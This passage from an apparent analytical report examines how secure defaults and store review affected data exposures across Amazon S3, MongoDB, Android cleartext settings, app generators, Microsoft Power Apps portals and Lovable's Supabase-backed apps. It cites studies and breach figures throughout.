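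Leaving existing buckets alone avoided breaking websites that depended on them, but it left old mistakes in place. Owners of old buckets could turn on the block themselves, if they knew about it and were still operating. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Data on the Danger of Publicly Exposed S3 Buckets* describes a marketing company called Reindeer that went out of business and left 50,000 customer files in an open bucket. Neither a default for new buckets nor a warning email fixes a case like that.

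### Before and after April 2023

Both large scans took place before the 2023 change, so they can't show its effect. The closest before-and-after figures come from Datadog's customers, who pay for monitoring and may be more careful than most.

In September 2022, 2% of the S3 buckets in Datadog's sample were public, and 36% of the organisations that used S3 had at least one. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) puts the public share at 1.5% in 2023 and 1.48% in 2024. The 2022 figure comes from a smaller sample and perhaps a different definition, so the drop between 2022 and 2023 may not be real. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of buckets covered by a public access block rose from 73% to 79%, but the public share barely changed, so most of the newly covered buckets would presumably have stayed private anyway.

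The Amazon figures alone don't support Datadog's conclusion that secure defaults are "extremely powerful", but they don't show that the default failed. Much of its effect may have come after 2018, when the website's default changed, and many of the remaining public buckets may be public on purpose. Old buckets also remain in the total, which slows any change in the average.

Datadog has a stronger case with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, and the public share of Azure's storage containers fell from 5% to 2.6% within a year. New containers can't easily explain the whole drop, because even if all of them were private, the total number of containers would have had to almost double. Owners probably made some old containers private too, or the mix of Datadog's customers changed.

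If the new defaults mainly stopped accidents, the share of remaining public buckets that contain sensitive files should also have fallen. The limited evidence shows no clear fall. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security company Tenable found sensitive data in nearly one in ten public storage buckets between October 2024 and March 2025. That is close to the 10.6% that Cable and colleagues found, but Tenable used different methods and a different sample, so the match could be a coincidence.

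A better test would compare buckets created shortly before April 2023 with those created shortly after, separating buckets created through Amazon's website from those created by scripts. Datadog makes a similar comparison for an Amazon setting that protects the login credentials of virtual servers. In 2024, 42% of servers launched within the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. For buckets, such a comparison would show how many deployers remove the block and whether the website's users were already safer before the change.

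Tafani-Dereeper reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (2025) that adoption of public access blocks is levelling off. He notes that the 2023 default doesn't cover older buckets, and that open storage was still leaking medical and financial records in 2025.

### MongoDB, where doing nothing left the data open

MongoDB is a database program that people can install on their own rented servers. Many installations accepted connections from anywhere on the internet without a password. In a wave of attacks in 2017, criminals searched for these databases, wiped them and left ransom notes. Continella and colleagues cite a news report that one round hit 26,000 databases, and warn that criminals could do the same to S3 buckets that strangers can write to.

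An S3 owner had to do something to expose a bucket, but a careful beginner who followed MongoDB's installation instructions and changed nothing else could end up with an open database. Supabase databases behind AI-built apps can also be open when nobody has written the rules that keep strangers out.

Since 2014, MongoDB databases installed from the official Linux packages had accepted connections only from the same machine by default. Other kinds of installation didn't get that protection until version 3.6 in late 2017. As with S3, the safer default applied to only one method of setup for years before it applied to all of them, and databases on older versions didn't change until their owners upgraded.

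The new default still didn't require a password. A developer whose website ran on a different server had to let the database accept outside connections, and without a login or a firewall, that database was as exposed as those of the 2017 victims. Block Public Access handles this better, because it stays in place when an owner loosens a permission to get an application working.

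## App stores: who publishes, what review checks, and whether defaults hold

Apple and Google check each app before it appears in their stores, whereas nobody at Amazon looks at a storage bucket before its owner makes it public. App stores therefore have a review step as well as defaults. They also list each app's publisher, so analysts can see who started publishing when apps became easier to build.

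### New apps since 2016

The year with the most new iPhone apps so far came long before AI could write apps. The Star's *‘Vibecoded’ apps are flooding the App Store. Is that good for Apple?* (2026) gives estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives a competing count.

| New apps in Apple's App Store | Sensor Tower | Appfigures |
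|---|---|---|
| 2016 (peak) | about 890,000 | over 1 million |
| Lowest year since | about 420,000 (2022) | 424,000 (2023) |
| 2025 | about 600,000 | 557,000 |
| First half of 2026 | about 560,000 | no figure |

The firms disagree about how high the peak was and which year was lowest, but their counts follow the same pattern. MacStories' *App Store Chaos* (2026) warns that Sensor Tower has no direct access to Apple's data and extrapolates from what it can collect. Sensor Tower estimates that twice as many new apps appeared in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. The technology news site The Information reports 235,800 for the first quarter, which leaves about 324,000 for the second, so new apps were arriving faster in the second quarter.

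The number of new apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, though building an app probably didn't become harder. Appfigures attributes the fall to crowded categories, where would-be developers thought they were less likely to succeed. In terms of the selection argument, the effort stayed much the same but the expected benefit shrank. Appfigures attributes the recovery only partly to AI. Small developers had also learned to find customers through TikTok and Instagram, and subscriptions had made small apps profitable. These two changes make publishing more attractive to both skilled and unskilled people, so some of the newcomers may have come for reasons unrelated to easier building.

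### Who the new publishers are

Growth in the number of apps can come from new developers or from existing ones publishing more. In *Is the Era of Mobile AI Slop Games Here?*, the games consultancy Naavik uses Sensor Tower's data to separate the two for mobile games. Naavik counts a publisher as recurring if it released another game in the previous 12 months, and as new otherwise. In the year to February 2026, the number of new publishers on Apple's store grew by 21%, while the number of recurring ones fell by 7%. On Google Play, the number of new publishers grew by 82% and the number of recurring ones by 17%.

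This is good evidence that the mix of publishers changed, and games made up 72% of new releases in 2025, according to Outlook Respawn. But a studio that returns after a 13-month break counts as a new publisher, and so does an experienced maker of other apps who releases a first game. The publisher may not have written the code either, since one app generator can produce apps for many publishers.

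A first-time App Store publisher may also be a good programmer. The Star describes Marco Pérez, a software engineer in Chicago who had never made a mobile app. He spent five weeks building a news reader with AI tools, and 1,300 people downloaded it. His second app, which turns photos into digital postage stamps, took about a week and had 20,000 downloads.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, analysed more than 160,000 Product Hunt launches from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Solo founders drove most of the growth in launches, but their products held people's attention less well afterwards. Teams continued to take a larger share of the top ranks.

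Solo founders can be skilled, and a team of five may include nobody who knows about security. But a solo founder, like the club secretary, has no colleague to ask about it.

### Existing developers write far more code and release somewhat more

Growth comes from existing developers as well as newcomers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers before and after they adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the adopter's own week may have been using AI privately.

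Their basic measure is the commit, a saved batch of changes to a program. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, and by 140% when developers also used agents they supervised. Adding agents that work unattended brought the increase to 180%. However, the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further work, such as reviewing and testing. Their best fit to the data gives the earlier output a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the further work. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the work put into the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

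(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

As A grows without limit, this approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. However much code AI supplies, the next stage can grow by at most 59% unless people put in more work there or AI takes over some of it. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and note that newer agents already do some of the later work. Someone might also notice a security flaw during the remaining human stages, so automating them could increase releases while removing a check.

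The 30% rise in releases applies to people who already had GitHub accounts and wrote code. Demirer and colleagues left out tools such as Replit and Lovable, whose users are mainly non-developers. Their app store figures, however, include apps from everyone. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026.

Use didn't keep up with the number of new apps. Ratings are a rough measure of use, and each month's new iPhone apps together received about as many in their first three months in 2025 as in 2024. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Sensor Tower estimates that total downloads from Apple's store grew by 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026.

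These figures bear on how many people a flawed app can harm. In the invented example of experts and novices, the outcome depended on novices' systems staying small, and most new apps do stay small. But the number of new apps with a real audience may still be growing. The share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, so the number of such apps rises if the total number of new apps grows by more than half.

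Impressions of the new apps' quality are mixed. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (spring 2026) reported that both seasoned and first-time developers were sending the site more apps, and that overall quality hadn't fallen much. A later article on the site called many of the new apps mediocre, but said there were hidden gems among them. MacStories mostly sees apps whose developers write to it, and these may be better than average.

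None of this measures safety. A reviewer can like an app without knowing that strangers can access its database, and a dull app that stores no data has little to leak. Download figures show how many people a flaw could affect, but not whether the app has one.

### What store review can catch

Apple manually reviews every app before its first release and before each update. A reviewer can notice that an app crashes, misleads users or contains forbidden material. It is much harder to tell from the app who else can read the data it sends, because that depends on server settings, which the developer can change after approval.

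The surge has put Apple's reviewers under pressure. The Star reports that app makers complained of longer waits, and that one developer in March 2026 had waited about a month. Apple said that this app had needed extra technical review and that the company consistently reviewed 90% of submissions within 48 hours. If new apps are reviewed as quickly as updates, about 56,000 of the new apps from the first half of 2026 would still have waited longer than that. Apple's figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether Apple kept up with twice as many new apps by hiring more staff, automating more of the work, or spending less time on each app. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, thinks the main risks are more junk and an easier way in for "a bad actor".

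Researchers have tested Google's review directly by looking at how apps check *certificates*, the digital documents that servers use to prove their identity. If an app skips this check, an attacker on the same network can pose as the real server and read everything the app sends, even over an encrypted connection. In 2016 and 2017, Google announced that Google Play would block apps with unsafe versions of this check.

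In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2020) tried to publish deliberately vulnerable apps on Google Play, which caught only trivial cases and accepted most of the dangerous code already described in research from 2012. They also found unsafe checks in 5,511 of 15,000 Android apps (37%), though some of that code may never run.

OWASP's *Android Network Communication* notes that since July 2016 Google Play has rejected apps that contain vulnerable versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Such versions are easier for a store to find than unsafe certificate checks, because a store can look for a known faulty version automatically, while developers can write an unsafe check in many ways.

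Apple has also acted against apps that build other apps. The Information reports that Apple removed Anything, an app for people without coding experience, for breaking its rules. A week earlier, the site had reported that Apple was blocking updates to vibe coding apps while leaving the earlier versions in the store. If people can create and run software inside an app that Apple has already approved, that software can avoid Apple's review. Apple also has a financial reason to object, because it takes 15% or 30% of purchases made inside apps and might not get that commission on software that never passes through the store. Because of this, these actions don't show how much of Apple's concern is about safety.

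### Google Play's testing rule for personal accounts

In November 2023, Google began requiring anyone with a new personal developer account to test an app with at least 20 people for 14 days before publishing it. It later reduced the minimum to 12 testers. Since August 2023, it has instead asked businesses opening new accounts for a DUNS number, an identifier that helps verify that a company exists.

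Naavik says that these and other measures halved the number of new Android games by mid-2024, but one of the others, a spam sweep in August 2024, came too late to explain that fall. The number of new apps on Google Play had also been falling long before the testing rule. According to Demirer and colleagues, it dropped from over 120,000 a month in mid-2020 to about 42,000 in January 2025. The rule probably kept some people out, but these figures don't show how many.

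The rule also did not stop the later influx. The number of new Android game publishers grew 82% while it was in force, compared with 21% on Apple's store, which has no such requirement. Part of the Android growth may be a rebound from a very low level. Across all kinds of apps, however, monthly releases at least doubled on Apple's store, while those on Google Play recovered by around 40%.

How hard the rule is to meet depends on whom a developer knows. The club secretary could ask 12 members with Android phones to try a membership app for two weeks. A programmer working alone in a new city might find it much harder to recruit testers, despite knowing more about security. The rule therefore selects for patience and contacts, neither of which has an obvious link to skill at building safe apps.

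Testers can report a crash or a confusing menu, and twelve club members might well point out that the app shows everyone the juniors' phone numbers. They probably wouldn't discover that a stranger could download the same list directly from the server. The rule should work better against spam, because someone who creates dozens of accounts to publish near-identical apps has to find testers for each one.

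### Android's block on unencrypted connections

Android, Google's phone operating system, also changed a default that affected every kind of developer. Apps often exchange data with servers over HTTP, which doesn't encrypt it, or HTTPS, which does. Anyone on the same Wi-Fi network can read or alter what an app sends over HTTP.

Since Android 6 in 2015, developers have been able to block unencrypted connections in their own apps. Possemato and Fratantonio (2020), in *Towards HTTPS Everywhere on Android*, downloaded 125,419 widely installed apps in mid-2019 and found only 345 whose developers had explicitly blocked such connections throughout the app. Spring's optional password protection had likewise gone largely unused among the Bonn students.

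Android 9, released in August 2018, made the block a default for apps whose developers declared that they had built them for Android 9 or later, so older apps kept working. Google Play then made this declaration compulsory for new apps from August 2019 and for updates from November 2019. Existing apps therefore came under the new default when their developers next updated them. Amazon had no similar way to change old buckets, whose owners could leave them alone indefinitely. Apps that are never updated also remain outside Google's default.

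### How many developers switched it off

Possemato and Fratantonio downloaded the same set of apps again between April and June 2020 and obtained 108,542 of them. About a third now blocked unencrypted connections. Another 39% allowed them because their developers had built them for an older version of Android and hadn't overridden its default. Among the 65,722 apps built for Android 9 or later, about 46% had the block switched off.

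A much larger sample gives almost the same result. Oltrogge and colleagues examined 1,335,322 free apps, of which 565,910 were built for Android 9 or later. Developers could remove the block with a one-line switch for the whole app or with a settings file that could also make exceptions for particular addresses. They removed it with the switch in 174,369 apps and with the file in 84,060. Android ignores the switch when an app has a settings file, so the two groups shouldn't overlap. Together they make up 45.7% of the apps under the new default.

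Google reported a more positive result. According to Trend Micro's *Mobile Security*, Google announced that 80% of Android apps encrypted their traffic by default, up from 0% at the start of 2018. Google's figure may be higher because it used a different sample, or because it counted apps that made exceptions for only a few addresses as encrypted. Such exceptions can't explain much of the gap, because 41% of the apps under the new default in Oltrogge and colleagues' sample allowed unencrypted connections to any address.

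Still, the default worked much better than the option had. Just over half of the developers left the block on, whereas hardly anyone had turned it on when it was optional.

Developers kept another Android default far more often. A phone's owner, or someone with access to the phone, can install extra certificates that allow a third party to read encrypted traffic. Android 7 stopped apps from trusting these certificates unless the developer chose otherwise. Of the 1,098,479 apps that this change covered, only 8,606 (0.8%) had settings that restored the trust. The paper's figure of 8.67% is the share among apps with a custom settings file.

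Largely the same developers faced both defaults, so differences in skill can't explain why they overrode the block on HTTP so much more often. A more likely reason is that blocking HTTP could stop advertisements from loading or cut an app off from an old server, while the Android 7 change rarely broke anything because few finished apps need to trust extra certificates.

### Why they switched it off

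Many developers copied the setting. Possemato and Fratantonio found identical rules across large groups of apps and traced some of them to Stack Overflow and to the instructions for advertising libraries, which are ready-made code for fetching and displaying ads. Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps with a snippet from the instructions for one such library, MoPub. The snippet allowed unencrypted connections everywhere except to example.com, a placeholder address that the developers had left unchanged.

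Of the 29 most common advertising libraries, 11 came with instructions for developers to allow unencrypted connections. None of the instructions explained the risk. One set described the change as "required for target SDK28", the technical name for Android 9, as though Google had required it. Some included a sample configuration that removed the block on these connections without saying so.

Ads come from many companies through automatic auctions, so the libraries can't know in advance which addresses the winning ads will use or whether they will support HTTPS. But the exception may seldom be necessary in practice. Possemato and Fratantonio monitored MoPub inside one popular game and saw it contact 83 addresses, 82 of them over HTTPS. The remaining address, on one of MoPub's own servers, supplied a single image. This experiment covered only one game, so other apps may have received more unencrypted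 ads.

However, advertising can't explain most of the overrides. In the 2020 sample, fewer than one in ten apps contained a library that Possemato and Fratantonio knew to require unencrypted connections. About 76% of apps with such a library allowed unencrypted connections, compared with 66% of apps without one, many of which were still under the old default.

Some overrides were unnecessary. Oltrogge and colleagues checked the addresses developers had exempted and found 8,935 apps with exceptions for servers that supported HTTPS. Most of these servers automatically redirected visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, but an attacker can interfere with the first unencrypted request before the redirect happens. The redirect may have convinced developers that the exception was harmless.

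### Large companies did it too

Large, established developers also override the defaults, which doesn't fit the idea that careless newcomers are the main problem. Oltrogge and colleagues found that WhatsApp and Google's YouTube and Gmail all permitted unencrypted connections. Popular apps were also more likely to have a custom settings file. About 4% of apps with 10 to 50 downloads had one, compared with 47% of apps with 100 million to 500 million. In every download band, most of these files dealt with unencrypted connections.

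The breakdown by popularity covers only the settings file, and about twice as many apps used the one-line switch, so it doesn't show that large developers overrode the default more often. Large companies may prefer the file because it allows exceptions for particular addresses, while small developers may prefer the simpler switch. Popular apps also tend to be more complex and to rely on more outside code. The figures do show that experienced teams override safe defaults when the defaults get in their way, as the famous bucket leaks also suggested.

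Oltrogge and colleagues installed 40 apps that had removed the block on HTTP and watched their traffic to see whether they used it. Of 20 chosen at random, 13 sent user data over HTTP. Much of this was advertising and tracking data, but a smart-home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. Of another 20 chosen because they were likely to handle sensitive data, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 exposed login details. The samples are small, but they rule out the possibility that developers who removed the block all encrypted everything anyway.

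Later studies still find the same setting. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found three apps whose settings allowed unencrypted traffic, including one that allowed it to the app's own server. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) found that allowing unencrypted traffic was the most common fault in apps' network settings. Neither paper gives an updated share of all Android apps that allow it, so it is unclear whether fewer developers now remove the block.

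### Outside code and narrower exceptions

Default settings may not protect even a developer who leaves them alone. Android relies on the networking library that makes each connection to enforce the block on HTTP. Possemato and Fratantonio tested ten popular networking libraries and found that three ignored the block, including libraries used in tens of thousands of popular apps. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) found that some libraries also replace an app's normal certificate checks with faulty ones, or with none, for every connection the app makes. A newcomer could therefore publish an unsafe app by adding such a library, without changing any settings.

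Developers who need an exception often make it far too wide. About nine in ten of the apps that removed Android's block removed it for every address. An exception can be much narrower. Facebook's advertising library, for example, requests an exception only for an address inside the phone itself, which exposes nothing to the network.

Most advertising libraries can't list their addresses in advance, so Possemato and Fratantonio designed an extension to Android's settings that applies exceptions to a particular library. An ad library could then load an unencrypted picture while the rest of the app, including its login page, stayed encrypted.

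## No-code tools before language models: app generators and Microsoft Power Apps

The Android developers who removed the block on unencrypted connections had at least written or pasted in a setting. Someone who builds an app with a no-code tool picks parts such as a login form or a calendar from menus, and usually never sees the code behind them. Low-code tools are similar but allow some programming. Both were common before language models could write software, so they show what happens when people deploy applications they can't inspect.

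### Citizen developers and the checks on their work

The software industry calls many of these builders *citizen developers*. The research company Gartner limits the term to employees outside the IT department who build applications for themselves or others, using tools their employer hasn't forbidden. Under that definition, the tennis club's secretary doesn't count unless the club employs them. Other writers use the term for anyone who builds software with little or no training.

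Survey results differ on how much citizen developers know about software. In a survey by Intuit, which made the low-code tool QuickBase, only 8% of respondents had traditional coding skills, according to DevX. *Who are Citizen developers?* (Noll, 2024) found that citizen developers averaged 3.5 years of experience in software, compared with 4 years for other technology professionals. But Noll's figures come from a survey of people who work on technology projects for a living, so they probably exclude people like a nurse who once built an app for swapping shifts.

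Whatever their skill, many of them build for other people. In a survey of 2,820 employees outside IT who create technology or analytics tools, Gartner (2021) found that half built for users beyond their own department, and 76% accepted responsibility for the risks or for making sure that their work was secure, followed regulations and didn't harm others. This is encouraging, though people can accept responsibility for security without understanding how a data feed works.

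The best figures on who checks this work come from *The Rise of the Empowered Citizen Developer* (McKendrick, 2017), a survey of 324 readers of two business technology magazines. Kintone, which sells a low-code tool, sponsored the survey.

| Employer's policy on building apps outside IT | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Allowed with IT oversight | 30% |
| No official policy | 26% |
| Not permitted | 16% |
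| Actively encouraged | 12% |
| Don't know | 16% |

Fewer than a third of respondents could therefore say that their employer required IT oversight, and the survey didn't ask what this involved. Oversight might mean a security review or just a list of who had built which app. Respondents in IT were much more likely than others to see data security as an obstacle to such apps (61% against 35%). Not all the builders were beginners. Respondents named programmers in departments other than IT as often as they named "power users", and outside consultants almost as often.

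Even security teams that want to check these apps may not be able to. Dark Reading's *Low-Code/No-Code Tools Are Popular but Untrusted* (2022) reports a survey of 136 IT and security decision-makers. About a quarter worried that they didn't know how to look for flaws in the apps, and another quarter had no complete list of the apps.

### Tracing 255,000 Android apps to their generators

If neither the builder nor the employer checks an app, its safety depends on the tool used to build it. *The Rise of the Citizen Developer* (Oltrogge, Derr and colleagues, 2018) examined online app generators, which are websites where people assemble a phone app by pointing and clicking. Some also publish the finished app in Google's store.

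Apps in the store aren't labeled with the generator that produced them, so the researchers looked for traces in the files. They made sample apps with each generator and compared them with a minimal "Hello World" app written with Google's standard programming tool, then used the differences to identify each generator's apps. Seattle Cloud signed all its customers' apps with the same digital key. Other generators left their own name in the app's identifier, in its code or in a settings file.

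The researchers then searched 2,291,898 free Android apps collected between August 2015 and May 2017. They traced 255,216 of them, or 11.1%, to 28 generators. That is a minimum, because they could recognise only the generators they had studied. The five largest generators accounted for nearly three quarters of the generated apps. Most of these apps had few users, but over 17,000 had at least 10,000 downloads.

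### The flaws that every customer received

Oltrogge and colleagues audited 13 of the generators. With each generator, they built a "Hello World" app, an app that fetched web pages and, where possible, an app with a login or a form. For each generator, they also picked ten customers' apps at random from the store and compared the code.

Eleven of the 13 generators gave every customer the same program. It contained the code for every feature on offer, and a separate configuration file determined which ones appeared. A florist's app and a football club's app could therefore differ only in that file. The other two generators, Andromo and Appinventor, included only the features that the customer had chosen.

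Because Seattle Cloud's apps all used the same program, a mistake in it affected every app. The program had a component that let any other app on the same phone read the Seattle Cloud app's internal files, one of which could contain the usernames and passwords for logging in to the app. The researchers searched all 60,314 Seattle Cloud apps in their collection and found the component in every one. A similar component was in 7,953 of the 8,074 apps made with another generator, Mobincube.

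The shared design also created risks that are rare in apps written individually. Apps from five generators downloaded their configuration file over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker could change it in transit, for example to add a fake login form. Because each app contained the code for every feature, the attacker could also switch on a faulty feature that the app's owner had never chosen. The apps also requested the permissions for every feature. The "Hello World" apps from these 11 generators, which only displayed a greeting, requested between 7 and 21 permissions, including access to the camera, contacts and location, while Andromo's equivalent requested one.

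All 13 generators had at least one security flaw. The paper reports more than 250,000 affected apps, but its counts for the 13 generators add up to about 244,000. For most of the flaws, that total also depends on the ten sampled apps being representative of all the others.

Paying customers got no better security than people who used free generators. A likely reason is that customers couldn't see the code, so a company gained little by making it safer. Security depended more on how the generator put apps together, and Andromo and Appinventor had the fewest problems. Their approach is harder to implement because any combination of features has to work. Andromo offered only 19 features, compared with Seattle Cloud's 128.

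Oltrogge and colleagues conclude that generators were making Android apps as a whole less secure. Their evidence is incomplete because they didn't compare the flaw rates of generated and hand-written apps. They also say that the generators made the same mistakes as ordinary developers. The number of flawed apps surely rose, since many of the generators' customers couldn't have published an app otherwise, but average security may not have changed.

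### One decision in place of thousands

Whether the shared program has a flaw depends on the skill of the few people who write the generator, and the customer's skill makes no difference. A security engineer who used Seattle Cloud would have published the same readable files as a florist. Experts and novices have the same rate of such flaws, so there is no composition effect.

Sharing a generator makes outcomes more extreme. Suppose that 60,000 people each write an app, and that each has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake (the figures are invented). If their mistakes are independent, about 6,000 apps will have the flaw, and the number will almost always be within 300 of that. Now suppose they all use one generator, whose programmers also have a 10% chance of making the mistake. Then there is a 90% chance that no app has the flaw and a 10% chance that all 60,000 do.

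The average is 6,000 either way. For N apps and a probability r, the expected number of flawed apps is Nr in both cases, but the variance grows from Nr(1 − r) to N²r(1 − r). An attacker who finds the flaw in one app can also use it against all the others.

Prevention becomes much cheaper per app, however. If the generator's owner pays for 600 hours of expert review, each of the 60,000 apps bears the cost of only 36 seconds. A florist could not buy a useful security review for that price. The owner can therefore afford a far lower r than its customers could achieve alone, if it has a reason to spend the money.

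Repairs can spread in the same way, but their speed depends on where the flaw is. If it is on the generator's servers, such as a missing encrypted connection, one change there can protect every app that already supports encryption. A flaw in the apps themselves takes longer to fix, because someone has to rebuild and republish each app, and users have to install the update. Some apps will not get the fix. Of the 27,130 apps from the generator Biznessapps, 5,137 had expired licences, so their owners may no longer have been maintaining them.

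Oltrogge and colleagues were still reporting the flaws to the companies when they published, so their paper shows how errors spread through a generator but not whether repairs spread too.

### How Power Apps feeds became readable without a login

Microsoft's 2021 fix for a similar problem is better documented. Power Apps is Microsoft's low-code tool for business applications. One product, Power Apps portals, let organisations build public websites, such as one for booking vaccinations. The site stored its information in tables in a Microsoft database and used a *list* to display records from a table. The builder could also switch on a *data feed* for a list, a web address where other programs could collect the records.

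*Table permissions* were supposed to control who could read which records. By default they kept out visitors who hadn't logged in, but they applied to a list only if the builder switched on a setting called "Enable Table Permissions", which was off by default and on a different tab from the feed. If the builder turned on the feed but not that setting, anyone who found the address could read the records, even if the builder had written permissions for the table.

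Unlike a MongoDB user, a Power Apps builder had to switch on the feed to expose the data, but might have done so only to connect another program.

UpGuard's *By Design* (2021) describes how the security company found the problem. On 24 May 2021, one of its analysts came across a portal whose feed revealed personal information. The portals all shared a few Microsoft domain names, so UpGuard could find others by guessing addresses and using search engines. It could then display a portal's feeds by adding a standard ending to the address. UpGuard found more than a thousand lists that anyone could read, across a few hundred portals.

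### 38 million records, some of them Microsoft's own

After examining the lists by hand, UpGuard notified 47 organisations that they were exposing personal information. It put the total at 38 million records. These are some of the largest lists it describes:

| Organisation | Records in its largest list | What the list contained |
|---|---|---|
| J.B. Hunt, a haulage company | 905,228 | Names and contact details, 253,288 of them with apparent Social Security numbers |
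| State of Indiana | 747,980 | Names, birth dates, home addresses and phone numbers |
| Denton County, Texas | 632,171 | Vaccination appointments, with names and birth dates |
| American Airlines | 470,400 | Names, job titles and contact details |
| New York City Department of Education | 412,220 | Names and district numbers |
| Microsoft | 332,000 | Names, phone numbers and employee numbers from a payroll help site |
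| Maryland Department of Health | 280,410 | Apparent Covid-19 testing appointments |

The 38 million is a count of records, and one person can appear in several. Indiana's two main lists held 1,087,240 records about 749,618 people. UpGuard's report gives sizes for lists that total only about 6.3 million records, so it doesn't show where most of the 38 million came from.

Teams at Microsoft, which designed the setting, made the same mistake as its customers. They left several portals exposed, including one for managing customer programmes that held 277,400 contacts. Several government bodies told UpGuard that they had reviewed the security of their portals and missed the problem. Microsoft's documentation warned that the feeds would be public without table permissions, but the warning evidently wasn't enough to prevent these exposures.

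UpGuard doesn't say who built each portal. Some builders may have been citizen developers and others professional programmers or consultants, so we can't tell from this case which group made the mistake more often. There is also no failure rate, though Jercich reports in *Cybersecurity company flags Microsoft Power Apps data leak of 38M records* that a Microsoft representative said only a small subset of customers had set up their portals this way.

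### From "by design" to a new default

UpGuard reported the problem to Microsoft on 24 June 2021. Five days later, Microsoft closed the case because it considered the behaviour "by design". This position had some merit, since the software worked as documented and some portals need public data, such as the locations of vaccination sites. UpGuard agreed that the problem wasn't strictly a software vulnerability, but argued that Microsoft should handle it like one, because fixing it required changing the product.

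With the case closed, UpGuard had to warn the organisations one at a time. It first contacted New York's public transport authority through a complaint form on 2 July. The employees' data was still public ten days later. An analyst then got a city employee's number through a mutual friend, and the data was secured by 16 July.

The customers also depended on Microsoft to find out whether anyone had taken their data, because Microsoft kept the records of who had visited their portals. Indiana's health department had to get those records from Microsoft before it could confirm that only UpGuard had downloaded the information.

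Microsoft eventually warned its government customers, and several of their public lists were closed by the end of July. It also released Portal Checker, a tool that finds lists anyone can read. UpGuard reported that new portals would have table permissions on by default.

The final change went further by enforcing table permissions on every list and form on new sites, whatever the builder had chosen in the old setting, according to Microsoft's record of product changes. It also affected existing sites, where a list's feed would work only if suitable permissions were in place. Amazon, by contrast, had left existing buckets unchanged when it introduced its new default.

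The security company Zenity tested the repair and reported the results in *The Microsoft Power Apps Portal Data Leak Revisited*. Its researchers could still switch off the old setting by sending a command directly to Microsoft's system, and the website then showed it as off, but the feed still didn't release the data. Microsoft had in effect replaced a default with a fixed limit. Builders could still publish a table, but only by writing a permission that explicitly allowed it.

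A repair like this can also break feeds that were meant to be public. An organisation that had deliberately published a feed of vaccination sites would have lost it until someone added the right permission. Microsoft accepted that disruption for existing feeds, probably because leaving them open would have been worse. From October 2022 it also made new sites private until someone with the right authority made them public, and stopped offering these feeds on new sites.

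### Exposures after the change

Builders kept exposing data by giving the public permission to read it. *Data leaks from websites built on Microsoft Power Pages* (Cluley, 2024) describes a series of leaks from the renamed product, including 1.1 million records of employees of Britain's National Health Service. Aaron Costello, the researcher who found the leaks, blamed incorrect access settings. CyberScoop reports that by then Microsoft displayed a warning icon beside any permission that gave anonymous visitors access to a whole table.

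Field Effect's *Power Pages misconfigurations expose D365 data* (August 2026) described an extortion campaign in which criminals published millions of records from several organisations. The criminals most likely got the records from sites that allowed anonymous access, without exploiting any flaw in Microsoft's software.

The new default was meant to stop builders from publishing data just because they hadn't changed a setting. These later leaks seem to involve permissions that someone had granted, so they don't show that the default failed. Nobody has published the share of sites exposing personal data before and after 2021, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

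Automatic checks can help with the permissions that remain, but they can't reliably distinguish mistakes from deliberate choices. Microsoft's *Security issues (preview)* describes a later checking tool that reports a failure if any permission lets anonymous visitors read a table. The tool would flag a list of vaccination sites that was meant to be public as well as a list of patients exposed by mistake.

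Microsoft could sometimes tell in advance which data would be sensitive and which would be public. UpGuard found a list for medical appointments with the same technical name on four portals, which suggests that it came from a Microsoft template. If so, Microsoft knew what the list was for before any customer entered patient data, and could have protected it more strictly than a list of clinic addresses.

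## AI app builders: Lovable and databases readable without a login

Customers of Lovable, an AI app builder based in Stockholm, start by typing what their app is for. The tennis club's secretary might ask for a site where members can log in, see their details and correct their phone numbers. Lovable's AI writes the pages and sets up a database, and the secretary can put the site online the same day. People start a million projects on Lovable every week, according to Supabase, which provides the databases for many of them.

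### The browser talks directly to the database

Many websites have a server between the visitor and the database. The server's code controls what each visitor can see, and only the server holds the database password. Lovable's usual design has no such server. ML6's *The Anatomy of a Lovable App And its boundaries in enterprise software* (2026) explains that Lovable generates the part of the app that runs in the visitor's browser and connects it directly to a Supabase database.

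The browser sends a key with each request, and anyone can copy this key because it is in the page's code. It tells Supabase which project the request is for but doesn't verify who sent it. According to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner, this limited public access is expected, and its safety depends on correct *row-level security*, the database rules that set who may read or change each record. Palmer, in *CVE-2025-48757*, notes that Lovable's apps rely only on these rules, so nothing else protects the data if a rule is wrong.

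A separate setting controls whether strangers can open the app. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that some AI app builders make apps public unless the user changes this setting.

### Two members, five possible rules

Suppose the club's table of members has two records, one for Ana and one for Ben, each with a name and a phone number. When Ana logs in, the page requests her record from the database. But the request comes from a browser, which its user controls, so Ana or anyone else could request the whole table instead, and only the rules determine what the database returns.

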